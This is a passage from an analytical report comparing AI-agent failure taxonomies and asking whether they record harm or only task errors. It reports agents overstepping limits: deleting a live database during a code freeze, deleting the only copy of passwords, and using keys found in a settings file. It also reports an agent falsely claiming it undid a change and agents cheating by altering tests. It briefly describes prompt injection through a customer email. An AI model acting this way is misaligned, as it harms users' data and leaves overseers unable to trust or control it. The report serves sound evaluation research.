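To measure how much its lists for different systems overlap, the AdaMAST team uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets have in common by the number that appear in at least one of them:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose the shop's list has five codes: repeats a rejected call, skips a planned check, reports unverified success, enlarges a refund, and confuses two customers. A hotel's list also has five: repeats a rejected call, skips a planned check, books the wrong dates, ignores the cancellation policy, and double-books a room. The lists share two of eight distinct codes, so the index is 2/8, or 0.25, even though 40% of the codes on each list also appear on the other.

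The average index for AdaMAST's lists was 0.14 across six domains, including competitive programming, science questions and a simulated marketplace. Two lists of 20 codes with that index would share about five codes.

The figure is low partly because nearly half the codes in the six lists are domain codes, which are specific to a subject by design. Differences in list length also limit the overlap. The shortest list has 13 codes and the longest 44, so their index couldn't exceed 0.30 even if the longer list contained every code in the shorter one.

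Overlap in system codes alone averaged 0.47 but varied widely. The lists for science questions and for the marketplace had identical system codes, while those for competitive programming and for arithmetic with written passages had none in common. Measuring the overlap between two lists built from separate runs of the same system would help interpret all these figures, because it would show how much the codes vary without a change of system.

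A fixed general list of failure categories lets researchers compare systems. Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT and ChatDev with the same model on the same programming tasks. MetaGPT had 60 to 68 per cent fewer system design and inter-agent misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. If each system had its own list, this comparison would require mapping between the lists, which would add errors.

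A local list fits better. AdaMAST derived the code "Reports a partial test run as full success" from runs of the coding agent Claude Code, and this code points to a particular repair, whereas "no or incomplete verification" does not. But AdaMAST can also revise a list as the system changes. During one long experiment on competition problems, the list shrank from 36 codes to 16. If a developer compares failure counts from before and after such a revision, part of the difference comes from the change in codes.

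Most teams would benefit from keeping a short general list of failure categories for reports, with local codes under each category. The shop and the hotel could then compare their rates of missing verification, and each could still see which check its own agent had skipped. This works only if each local code clearly belongs under one general category. The disagreements over mapping MAST suggest that teams should test this on real episodes.

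### Using the categories to repair an agent

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev, keeping the model (GPT-4o) and the users' requests the same. They changed the roles to give the chief executive the final say, so that the chief product officer would not make the chief executive's decisions, and task success rose by 9.4 per cent. Separately, they added a step that checks the finished program against the overall aim of the task, and success rose by 15.6 per cent.

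The tests used ProgramDev, a set of 30 fairly simple tasks such as writing a Sudoku game. If the gains are percentage points, they amount to about three and five extra programs, and the gain of three could easily be luck. Success rates stayed low after both changes. Disobeying a role makes up only 1.5 per cent of MAST's labels across all systems, so either this failure matters more in ChatDev or the new instructions helped in other ways too.

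AdaMAST's experiments are more informative because they include the fixed MAST list as a baseline. In the runtime tests, a coding agent pauses at set points, checks its recent steps for the failures on a list, and fixes any it finds. In the selection tests, a program uses a list to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each command-line task, without information on which attempts succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

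| Test | No list | MAST's list | AdaMAST's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime: Claude Code, 150 sessions | 64.0 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| Runtime: SWE-agent, 50 sessions | 50 | 68 | 70 |
| Selection: attempts by Terminus 2 | 61.8 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| Selection: attempts by Claude Code | 57.5 | 69.0 | 72.4 |
| Selection: attempts by ForgeCode | 81.8 | 88.8 | 89.9 |

MAST's general list achieves at least half of the gain in every row. SWE-agent solved 35 tasks with AdaMAST's local list and 34 with MAST's. In the selection tests, the local list led by four tasks, three and one. These consistent leads are mildly encouraging, but each is small.

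Pausing also helps without the list. When SWE-agent stopped at the same points and reflected in its own words, it solved 60 per cent, so pausing accounts for half of its improvement from 50 per cent. In a trial on 133 questions about documents, two versions of an agent paused and repaired their work, but only one had AdaMAST's list. The version with the list answered 69 correctly, against 59 for the other. It answered 20 questions correctly that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened on ten. A split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in ten.

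Matching the categories to the task made little difference to selection. When the AdaMAST team substituted a taxonomy built from competition maths and science problems, the program chose successful attempts by Terminus 2 slightly more often than with the matching taxonomy (74.2 per cent against 73.0). A list cut to five codes did as well as the full list of 44, and short excerpts from the raw logs did at least as well as the taxonomy. The AdaMAST team concludes that the selection software and general features of the traces, such as the number of errors, accounted for much of the selection performance.

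Transluce also reported that the success rate on InterCode, a set of interactive coding tasks, rose from 68.6 to 78 per cent after it used Docent to find and fix problems.

### Predicting failure and catching cheating

If a category captures something important about failure, it should help predict which unfinished runs will fail. Lu and colleagues tested this with AutoTraceGT's codebooks. A language model read the first part of each run and recorded which categories were present and which related ones occurred together. The researchers then trained standard machine-learning software to predict each run's outcome from those records.

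For comparison, the researchers had a language model write a simpler codebook from a few example runs, and also asked models to predict the outcome directly. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over four models. The AUC is the chance that a predictor rates a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | τ-bench (customer service) | Go-Browse (web tasks) | SWE-agent (bug fixing) |
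|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Simple codebook | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| AutoTraceGT's codebook | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both codebooks | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On τ-bench, AutoTraceGT's codebook did worse than the simple one with all four models. Combining the codebooks gave the best average on every dataset, so AutoTraceGT's categories contain information that the simple ones lack. Even with the combined codebooks, the predictor would rank a failed and a successful τ-bench run in the wrong order about a third of the time.

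Lu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to see which behaviours were associated with failure. In the web tasks, clicking a visible button was associated with success, but clicking one and then declaring the task finished without checking was associated with failure. This supports a category for missing checks, but it doesn't show that adding a check would have made those runs succeed, because agents may skip checks mostly on tasks they were going to fail anyway.

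AdaMAST's lists did little to help models judge whether a run had succeeded. On graduate-level maths problems, the smaller of two models scored 0.90 without any information about past failures and 0.90 to 0.93 with the list. The larger scored 0.85 without it and 0.83 to 0.86 with it. When the models had to go through the list code by code, their scores fell by 0.13 to 0.24. They found real faults in a run and concluded that it had failed, even when the agent had recovered and given the right answer.

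Zhong and colleagues tested whether behaviours they found with Hodoscope could help language models catch cheating. They spent less than ten minutes picking six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters, then added them to the instructions of models judging ImpossibleBench runs. The instructions already told the judges to look for cheating and said that changing the tests was unacceptable.

| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples |
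|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 |

The examples helped the weaker judges but hurt the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini. With the false-alarm rate held at 5 per cent, it caught 86 per cent of the cheating runs without the examples and 58 per cent with them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have focused it on particular tricks. This result is a reason to test a capable judge with and without trace-derived categories in its instructions.

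### What a successful repair proves

If a developer adds a check and more tasks succeed, she has good evidence that the change helps on those tasks. She has weaker evidence that the missing check caused the earlier failures, because the extra step also gives the agent more time and another chance to notice other problems. It helps to count how often the failure mode itself occurs before and after the repair.

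The AdaMAST team did this for one round of the Claude Code test, with 50 bugs. They removed any text that revealed which list the agent had used, and then a separate model labelled all the sessions with AdaMAST's 32 codes.

| Sessions with this code | No list | MAST's list | AdaMAST's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a partial test run as full success | 21 | 17 | 23 |
| Changes more than the fix requires | 7 | 1 | 4 |
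| Ignores import or syntax errors | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **All labels, 32 codes** | **51** | **36** | **48** |
| **Bugs fixed** | **30** | **34** | **35** |

The failures on AdaMAST's list occurred less often when the agent used MAST's list, which doesn't contain these codes, than when it used AdaMAST's (last column). We would expect the opposite if AdaMAST's list worked by warning the agent about those failures. The most common failure also became no rarer under AdaMAST's list, even though the agent had a description of it. These are small numbers from a single round, but they provide little evidence that the particular codes led to the five extra fixes.

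The SWE-agent test provides better evidence for one code. "Unclean patch contents" was the main failure in 13 sessions without a list and in none with AdaMAST's, while "ad-hoc validation only" rose from 12 sessions to 14. The list seems to have prevented the first fault but not the second, a difference that can't be seen in an overall success rate of 70 per cent.

A stricter test would use the labels to predict which failed runs a repair will fix. Suppose the shop's agent fails 30 refunds, and an annotator labels 12 of them "pays without opening the order". The owner then forces the agent to open every order before paying and reruns all 30. If ten of the 12 labelled runs now succeed and only one of the other 18 does, the label probably identifies a real cause. If four of the 12 and six of the 18 succeed, one third of each group, the repair would still be worth keeping, but the label would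 not have helped the owner predict where it would work. Since some runs would succeed on a second attempt anyway, she should also rerun all 30 without the repair.

Even passing this test would validate a category only for the outcome that the owner measured. All these experiments except Hodoscope's test on cheating count completed tasks or test predictions of task completion. Suppose a repair raises the shop's completed refunds from 70 in a hundred to 85, but the agent still attaches the customer list to one confirmation email in ten. The owner would see 15 more successes, but the extra confirmation emails would also send out one or two more copies of the list on average.

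## Whether the resulting categories describe harm or only task errors

The shop owner would notice the leaked customer lists sooner if her failure taxonomy had a category for them. MAST is a good taxonomy to check for such categories because it is widely used and Cemri and colleagues published a definition of every mode. It can be compared with the list of harms in *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which divides the consequences of unsafe agent runs into ten categories. Nine cover damage to privacy, finances, security and computer systems, health, emotional well-being, reputation, the information people rely on, public services, and fairness. The tenth, "functional and opportunity harm", covers any other losses caused by the agent doing its job badly.

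### The 14 modes, one at a time

Three questions distinguish a harm category from a task-competence error: whether the definition includes anything damaged or any limit on the agent's authority, whether the failure can occur without harm, and whether harm can occur without the failure. The table gives this report's own answers to the first two questions for each mode, using invented cases.

| MAST mode | Damage or limit named in the definition | A harmless case | A harmful case | ATBench harm |
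|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobey task specification | Constraints of the task | Writes a date in the wrong format | Deletes a database it was told to leave alone | Security and systems |
| Disobey role specification | Constraints of the role | A reviewer corrects a typo itself | A support agent approves a payment reserved for the manager | Financial |
| Step repetition | None, only delays and errors | Looks up the same order twice | Pays the same refund twice | Financial |
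| Loss of conversation history | None | Asks for the order number again | Forgets an allergy and recommends a snack with nuts | Health |
| Unaware of termination conditions | None | Two agents keep thanking each other | Agents keep calling an emergency line | Public services |
| Conversation reset | None, only lost progress | Greets the owner again | Makes a widow explain her husband's death again | Emotional |
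| Fail to ask for clarification | None, only incorrect actions | Guesses which lamp the owner means, correctly | Tells an employer that the wrong Mr Smith is in debt | Reputation |
| Task derailment | None, only unproductive actions | Suggests a new email template | Redesigns the template and misses a supplier's discount | Functional and opportunity |
| Information withholding | None, only effects on other agents' decisions | Leaves out the colour of the wrapping | Leaves out that the lamp gives electric shocks | Health |
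| Ignored other agent's input | None, only poorer decisions | Ignores a better subject line | Ignores a warning and publishes a false story | Information |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | None, only undesired behaviour | Opens two orders in a different sequence from the one planned | Plans to hide customers' addresses from one another, then shows them all | Privacy |
| Premature termination | None, only incomplete results | Omits a closing courtesy | Stops partway through hardship applications sorted by surname | Fairness |
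| No or incomplete verification | None, only undetected errors | Doesn't check a sum that is correct | Pays without opening the order | Financial |
| Incorrect verification | "Vulnerabilities in the system" | Checks the wrong order, but the totals match | Approves code that lets strangers log in | Security and systems |

None of the 14 definitions mentions a person, money, private information or lost data. Two mention constraints, which may be limits of authority, and the last mentions vulnerabilities, which somebody could later exploit. Every mode can lead to harm but can also occur without it. The pairings in the table are only examples, since a missed check could lead to any of the ten harms.

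The run with the attached customer list is enough to answer the third question for all 14 modes. If the agent also checks the payment and reports accurately, it harms the other customers without showing any of the modes. MAST's definition of "disobey task specification" refers to specified constraints, and the owner specified none, though a coder could still stretch the mode to cover the attachment by arguing that any shop owner expects confidentiality.

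ATBench's tenth category could change the answer to the second question. If doing the job badly counts as harm, nearly every failed task is harmful, and a taxonomy of task failures is by definition a taxonomy of harms. This is partly reasonable, because a customer who never gets her refund has lost something. But analysts should count this category separately, or a few leaked addresses will be hard to notice among many unfinished tasks.

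### A formatting slip and a deleted database

"Disobey task specification" is the clearest example of a label that doesn't indicate whether a failure caused harm. It covers the chess program that took coordinates instead of standard notation, and a Wordle game that ChatDev wrote with a fixed word list even though the researchers had asked for one without. These errors make the games worse for their players but affect nobody else.

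The same label fits an incident that *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) mentions as background to its study of coding agents. An agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. In another case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to modify any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent falsely reported that it had undone the change.

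Suppose an agent breaks its specification in 200 of 10,000 runs. It gets a format wrong in 196 of them and deletes data it was told to keep in the other four. The developer adds a format checker, which reduces the formatting errors to six. The total for this failure category falls from 200 to ten, a drop of 95 per cent, but the agent deletes data as often as before.

Al Hasan and Biswas have an equally broad category, "constraint and instruction violation", which applies to 221 of their 547 incidents. It causes less trouble there because they also record the harm separately. One incident can have several labels, so an incident in which an agent deletes files against instructions is also labeled "destructive operations", and the researchers rate the severity of each incident from 1 to 5.

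### Why MAST has no category for damage

One cause is how Cemri and colleagues define failure. They tie it to the task's objectives, so their annotators looked for whatever kept an agent from its goal. An annotator doing this could reasonably ignore the £310, because the refund task had gone wrong before the money moved.

The tasks also gave the agents little to damage. Adding up the runs in Cemri and colleagues' larger collection by task gives these totals.

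| What the agents were doing | Runs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing small programs from scratch | 790 | 48.1 |
| Answering maths and exam questions | 597 | 36.4 |
| General assistance with web pages and files | 195 | 11.9 |
| Fixing bugs in existing software | 30 | 1.8 |
| Using simulated email, shopping and other everyday services | 30 | 1.8 |

An agent that gets a maths problem wrong or writes a broken Sudoku game doesn't lose anyone's money. The AppWorld agents in the last row came closest to the shop's situation, because their supervisor held a user's login details, but everything they could spend or delete was simulated.

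Other studies suggest that whether the categories describe harm depends more on the material than on the method. Shekkizhar and colleagues coded runs in which agents represented buyers and sellers, and found failures such as revealing a client's highest price. Al Hasan and Biswas also used open coding and constant comparison, both grounded theory techniques, but on problems that users of coding tools had reported. Their categories include destructive operations (134 incidents), authorization bypass (100) and leaked secrets (44).

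The third cause is the focus on failures that a redesign could fix. Two incidents with the same repair then belong together, even if only one of them destroyed a database. A developer can respond to "no or incomplete verification" by adding a check, whereas "lost data" could call for a check, fewer permissions or a backup. Grouping failures this way is useful for repair, but it leaves out how much damage each one did, which someone studying harm needs to know.

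### The argument that competence errors cause harm

An agent can do damage without an attacker or a bad instruction if it has a mistaken belief and a tool for acting on it. If the refund agent pays without opening the order, its behaviour is the same whether its guess is right or wrong, and the harm depends on which of the two orders it happened to choose. On this view, a taxonomy of behaviour describes what a developer can control. Behaviour is also easier to measure than harm. An owner can tell within a week whether unchecked payments have become rarer, but she might wait a year for enough misdirected refunds to show a trend. A check added for one reason can also prevent harms that nobody had listed.

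The 547 incidents provide strong support. All arose in ordinary use, without an attack, and Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of them (60 per cent) as high or critical in severity. In total, 170 incidents involved lost data, 101 a security breach and 48 a financial loss. More than 65 per cent came from two everyday jobs, fixing bugs and setting up or configuring software, and about two thirds of those in each job were high or critical.

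One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent didn't check the size of the data, the price or what the developer already had, and chose a database meant for large companies. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A MAST annotator would probably call this missing verification.

Other MAST modes can be just as harmful. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent may do something destructive if software shortens a long conversation to make room and the summary omits an instruction such as "confirm before acting". MAST would label this as loss of conversation history. Li, Fung and colleagues also found that the 40 safety benchmarks they reviewed focus mostly on pressure from outside, such as attacks and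 harmful requests, rather than on risks from within the agent. Safety researchers may therefore be paying too little attention to the mistakes that MAST covers.

Lu and colleagues' customer-service runs fit the same argument, since the failed agents often acted irreversibly before checking the facts.

This evidence shows that ordinary mistakes can do serious damage, but not how often they do. Few people report a skipped check that had no consequences, so the 60 per cent is a share of reported incidents, not the chance that a mistake turns out badly. The study also can't show that ordinary tasks are more dangerous than attacks, because Al Hasan and Biswas deliberately excluded attacks. They had to infer causes from users' accounts, which rarely include a full trace. Lu and colleagues had the traces but compared runs by whether the task succeeded rather than by whether a customer lost money.

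Some of the incidents look more like skill than incompetence. A developer asked an agent to find out why part of a web service was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the developer's computer for passwords and keys, found some in a settings file, and used them in a request that exposed them in an outside company's logs. This was resourceful debugging, and a less capable agent might not have managed it. Better planning and checking would prevent many misdirected refunds, but could make this kind of harm more common.

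### Teams that check less and ignore what they find

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) test the argument most directly in *Aligning AI Teams*, where they measured both the agents' behaviour and its consequences. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers who each wrote part of the program. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

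In the main task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was required to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. No program can meet both goals on the test set, which has 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Even a perfect program could treat only 14 patients within the budget, so it would miss half the cases.

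With three of the five models, teams built much more dangerous programs than single agents did. Their programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, that means about 16 or 17 more missed cases out of 28. The differences for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1 were only about 1 and 5 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues then had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it endangered patients, and tried to fix it. In Mythos Preview's runs, teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work, and some explained a danger away or left it for someone else.

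The researchers fitted a series of regressions to see how much of the difference between single agents and teams these behaviours could explain. They started with that difference, averaged over the models, and added the behaviours one at a time. If a behaviour explains part of the difference, the remaining difference shrinks.

| Behaviours taken into account | Remaining advantage of single agents, in percentage points |
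|---|---|
| None | 24.1 |
| Testing | 18.4 |
| Testing and noticing | 16.8 |
| Testing, noticing and trying to fix | 3.9 |

Together, the three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the gap. Attempts to fix the problem account for more than half of the gap, and testing the complete program accounts for only about a quarter. These shares depend partly on the order in which the researchers added the behaviours. Testing corresponds to MAST's verification modes, but MAST has no mode for an agent that sees a danger and does not try to fix it. "Ignored other agent's input" fits only if another agent raised the problem.

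The remedies also suggest that more checking is not enough. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. Putting one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, worked better, especially when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements. The document alone raised the share of cases caught by about 15 points, with almost no change in testing or noticing. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious in their own decisions.

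Agents that obey their roles can also allow harm. A programmer agent that repaired a dangerous fault in a colleague's part of the program would arguably "disobey role specification" in MAST's terms, while one that stayed within its role and left the fault alone would not. A developer who tried to eliminate this failure mode could therefore make the sepsis program more dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues note, however, that staying within an assignment is often sensible, because agents that take initiative can also do damage.

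The study is good evidence that unsafe results and neglected checks go together on this task, but it leaves some doubt about whether the neglect causes the unsafe results. The researchers did not randomly assign agents to test or not to test. The model that labelled the transcripts was also given the outcome of each run, which may have biased it towards finding neglect in the bad runs, although it had to quote evidence. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams did 3 to 17 points worse, but the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

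The missed cases are also hard to classify because the task's two goals can't both be met. A team that misses half the patients may have made a mistake, or it may have chosen to save money. Every run on this task fails by MAST's definition, which doesn't distinguish a program that overspends from one that lets patients die.

### Separate labels for source, failure and harm

Li, Luo and colleagues record both errors and harms by giving each unsafe run three labels. The risk source is where the danger entered (8 categories), the failure mode is what the agent did (14), and the harm is the consequence (10). *AgentDoG* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on a model that monitors agents, uses the same scheme and explains that categories in a single list often overlap. Such lists often include both "prompt injection", in which someone plants instructions for the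 agent to follow, and "unauthorized access", even though planted instructions can lead an agent to access something without permission.

The shop's agent could produce any of these runs:

| Run | Risk source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two orders and pays the wrong customer | The agent's own failure | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action | Financial |
| Follows an instruction hidden in a customer's email and pays her £310 | Indirect prompt injection | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action | Financial |
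| Clears old orders without asking and corrupts the order system | The agent's own failure | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action | Security and systems |
| Pays the right customer and attaches the customer list | The agent's own failure | Unauthorized information disclosure | Privacy |

One failure mode can lead to several harms, and several failure modes can lead to the same harm. MAST's modes belong with the failure modes in the third column, where ATBench has close equivalents such as failing to validate a tool's output. Researchers could then measure which harms follow from missing verification, and how often, without having to settle whether it is itself a harm.

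The columns overlap. *AgentDoG* treats unauthorized access as a consequence in its introduction and as a behaviour in the next section. "Unauthorized information disclosure" is a failure mode, but the definition of privacy harm includes unauthorized disclosure too, so one fact will often decide both labels. Each run also gets only one label per column, so if the agent both pays the wrong customer and exposes her address, the annotator has to choose the principal harm.

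People can apply the harm labels fairly consistently. Three annotators labelled 50 unsafe runs, and their answers matched the official labels 84.7 per cent of the time for harm, 84.7 per cent for risk source and 67.3 per cent for failure mode. Harm was easier to classify than the agent's behaviour, which weakens the objection that harm is too subjective to code. Real logs would probably be harder to label, though, because each run in the test had been written to display a particular harm.

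Li, Luo and colleagues designed ATBench's categories from the top down rather than deriving them from traces. Their software picks a source, a failure mode and a harm, and a language model then writes a run to match. The links between failure modes and harms therefore reflect the designers' choices and can't show which mistakes lead to which harms in practice. ATBench also can't cover every combination of source, failure mode and harm, because there are 1,120 possible combinations and only 497 unsafe runs.

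Designed lists need revision too. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the three columns but adds categories for two newer kinds of agent. For OpenClaw, an agent that works across many applications, the paper adds or refines at least nine sources and failure modes, such as bypassing an approval step. It adds only one category of harm, which covers legal compliance and the ability to audit what an agent did. The harms agents can cause may change more slowly than the ways they fail. If so, a designed list of harms could be combined with failure modes derived from each system's traces.

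*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) also labels the mistake and its impact separately, and its impact labels include "no impact". It calls the two labels independent because the same mistake can have different consequences in different contexts. That is a good reason to record both. But if the labels were statistically independent, a run with a missed check would be no more likely to end in harm than any other run, and competence errors would not be useful warnings of harm. The paper's 400 example traces can't show whether the labels are statistically independent, because a language model wrote them.

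### Data that would measure the links

To measure how often a failure mode leads to harm, researchers need runs labeled for both the failure mode and harm, including runs where one or both did not occur. Each existing collection lacks part of this data.

| Data | What the researchers recorded | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues, 1,642 runs | Failure modes | Whether the agents damaged anything |
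| Al Hasan and Biswas, 547 incidents | Failures, severity and consequences | Runs where the same mistakes did no damage |
| Li, Luo and colleagues, 1,000 runs | Failure modes and harms of the unsafe runs | Natural frequencies, because the runs are synthetic |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, sepsis task | Testing, noticing, fixing and missed cases | Other kinds of task and harm |

Rahman and colleagues' coding runs also come close, since the team recorded both mistakes and unsafe actions. But they recorded 65 unsafe actions, too few to divide among many causes, and their definition of a mistake can leave out harmful actions.

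For the shop, suitable data might look like this invented set of 10,000 refunds:

| | Wrong person paid | Right person paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent didn't open the order** | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| **Agent opened the order** | 12 | 9,588 | 9,600 |
| **Total** | 32 | 9,968 | 10,000 |

The agent pays the wrong person in 5 per cent of the runs where it skips the check and in 0.125 per cent of the others, so this harm is 40 times as likely when the agent skips the check. That difference would strongly support the view that competence errors are precursors of harm. However, 95 per cent of the skipped checks did not lead to a wrong payment. The agent had also opened the order in 12 of the 32 cases where it paid the wrong person, so completely fixing this failure mode would still leave more than a third of the harm.

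The owner would need thousands of runs to see this, because 300 refunds would contain only about one wrong payment. She would also need the size of each loss, since one payment of £5,000 to a stranger matters more than 20 of £40. The table alone can't prove that skipping the check caused the losses, but she could test this by forcing the check in a randomly chosen half of the runs and comparing the money lost in each half.

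## Changing the procedure so that harm becomes visible

The shop owner could link skipped checks to misdirected payments because the invented table listed both for every refund. To get such a record from a real agent, the analyst needs to change the procedure by reading successful runs as well as failures, recording what changed in the environment and what the user authorised, and coding the consequences of each action separately from the failure mode.

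### Compare the environment before and after

The analysis has to include successful runs because an agent that succeeds most of the time causes most of its harmful side effects in those runs. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a task completed through a violation, such as bypassing an authorisation step or inventing a confirmation.

The log of such a run may not show the harm. For example, a tool that saves a file may return "saved" whether or not it replaced another file with the same name. To find out, the analyst takes snapshots of the files, records and settings before and after the run and lists the differences.

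In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), this comparison found damage that the benchmark's success check had missed. Agents damaged records 58 times on the study's main task. In 37 cases the agent altered the status of a planned change, and the check scored these as failures. In the other 21 it left the status alone but altered something else, such as the description or the implementation plan, and the check scored these as successes. These counts come from one task, so they are not a general rate, but any success check that covers only the fields named in the goal will miss damage to other fields.

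Some of the damaging runs read like refusals. The researchers expected this pattern to be common, but in a test they had planned in advance, using two new models, only one of 16 damaging runs looked like a refusal.

Unrequested changes can also be rare. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) audited every state-changing request in 5,825 runs on business software and found few duplicates and few unrequested writes. In one run, an agent created two problem records when the user wanted one, and still passed. The audit used the agents' requests and the platform's replies, not the final state of the environment, so it could have missed changes that the platform later made by itself.

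Snapshots alone can miss harm, because an agent can read a password or email a customer list without changing any files. The analyst therefore needs both the snapshots and the log.

### Write down what the user authorised

If the snapshots show that a file has disappeared, the analyst still has to know whether the user wanted it gone. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), each of 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets comes with a list of the changes that the user has authorised. Anything else that the agent changes is collateral damage:

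collateral damage = changes made − (authorised changes + the routine bookkeeping they involve)

For example, a request to move one meeting in a weekly series doesn't authorise the agent to cancel the series.

Across 2,211 runs by 11 models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and 12.8 per cent of the runs that met their goal. Ambiguous requests in 45 of the tasks inflate the second figure. In these tasks, the agent should ask before acting, for example when two emails fit the description of the one to forward. The tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as having met its goal, even if the agent guessed. The published rates imply that about 192 of the 252 "successful" runs with unauthorised changes were guesses of this kind. On the 156 tasks with a clear request, agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1 per cent of successful runs.

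Both kinds matter to the shop owner. An agent might guess between two orders when the task is ambiguous, or attach the customer list to a correct email when the task is clear. The benchmark measures only whether the agent stayed within its permission and whether outsiders could see the change, not how much damage the change did.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, extend the definition to cover reading. For an action *op*, it amounts to:

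Overeager(*op*) ≡ *op* ∉ *A* ∧ (*W* ≠ ∅ ∨ *Q* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅)

Here *A* is the set of actions that the user has authorised, explicitly or implicitly. *W* is what the action changes, *Q* is what it reads, and *R* is a list of sensitive places, such as folders that hold access keys. An action is overeager if it is outside *A* and either changes something or reads something in *R*. Plans that the agent never carries out don't count.

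In Qu and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent in casual language to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, named ".env.old", holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The run passed because the success check tested whether a rubbish file had been removed. Three of the four coding agents they tried on this request deleted the passwords.

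They built 500 such scenarios and used them in about 7,500 runs, with the agents' permission gates disabled. The share of runs with an overeager action ranged from 0.2 to 27.7 per cent, depending on the agent software and the model. With Sonnet 4.6, the share ranged from 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, to 27.7 per cent in Claude Code. The record therefore needs to list the agent software separately from the model.

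Qu and colleagues also found that telling the agent exactly what it may do changes the behaviour under study. In one set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 was never overeager when the prompt stated the limits of the user's consent, but the rate rose to 17.1 per cent when they removed that passage. In the main benchmark, where they varied several other features at the same time, the effect was only 2.6 percentage points. An analyst who wants to know how an agent infers its limits should therefore record the authorisation in the coding file and keep it out of the prompt.

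It also helps to record what the user's expectation was based on. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public reports about three coding agents. In one, a developer had set up rules against deleting branches (separate lines of work in a software project), and the tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch anyway, twice. Only three of the 30 episodes were this clear, with a control that the user had understood correctly but that failed. In 17, the control existed, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. If a coder writes only "exceeded authority", the record doesn't distinguish between these cases, which need different repairs.

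### Violations in runs that look finished

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on small jobs such as completing a function, deleting a file or running a test. It measured 11 things that can go wrong, including unrequested changes to code, files and the computer's set-up. The table gives the results for Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.5, as percentages of runs.

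| Type of job | Missed the goal | Deleted files without being asked | Left unrequested files | Changed the set-up unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing code | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| Managing files | 2.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Running or testing code | 0.5 | 0.0 | 79.0 | 28.0 |

In the file-management jobs, the agent missed the goal in only 2 per cent of runs but deleted files without being asked in 12 per cent. At least 10 per cent of runs therefore included such a deletion but still appeared to meet the goal. Some of these may not have met it, because a language model judged whether the agent had followed its instructions, and it agreed with human annotators in only 72 per cent of 200 cases.

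The 79 per cent in the last row is less serious than it looks, because many of these files are test scripts that the agent forgot to remove, and their owner might lose a few seconds deleting them. The most common problem in the whole study, the "file read" violation, is even harder to interpret. It occurred in up to 98.5 per cent of runs for some agents, but the measure covers both failing to open a necessary file, which is a missed check, and opening unnecessary files, which may breach privacy. The analyst therefore has to record what each boundary violation did, because a count of violations doesn't measure harm.

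### Code the consequences separately

An automated coder won't record consequences unless instructed to. The open-coding prompt of Lu and colleagues, for example, covers only the kind of behaviour, so it needs a separate field for the behaviour's effect.

| Field | What the coder writes |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The behaviour, using the existing codebook, or "none" |
| Authorisation | Whether the user permitted the action, and the basis for that judgement |
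| Effect | What changed, or who received what |
| Affected party | Who is worse off, including people outside the conversation |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the effect, at what cost and until when |
| Potential severity | How bad the result could reasonably have been |
| Realised harm | Documented damage, or "unknown" if nobody has checked |

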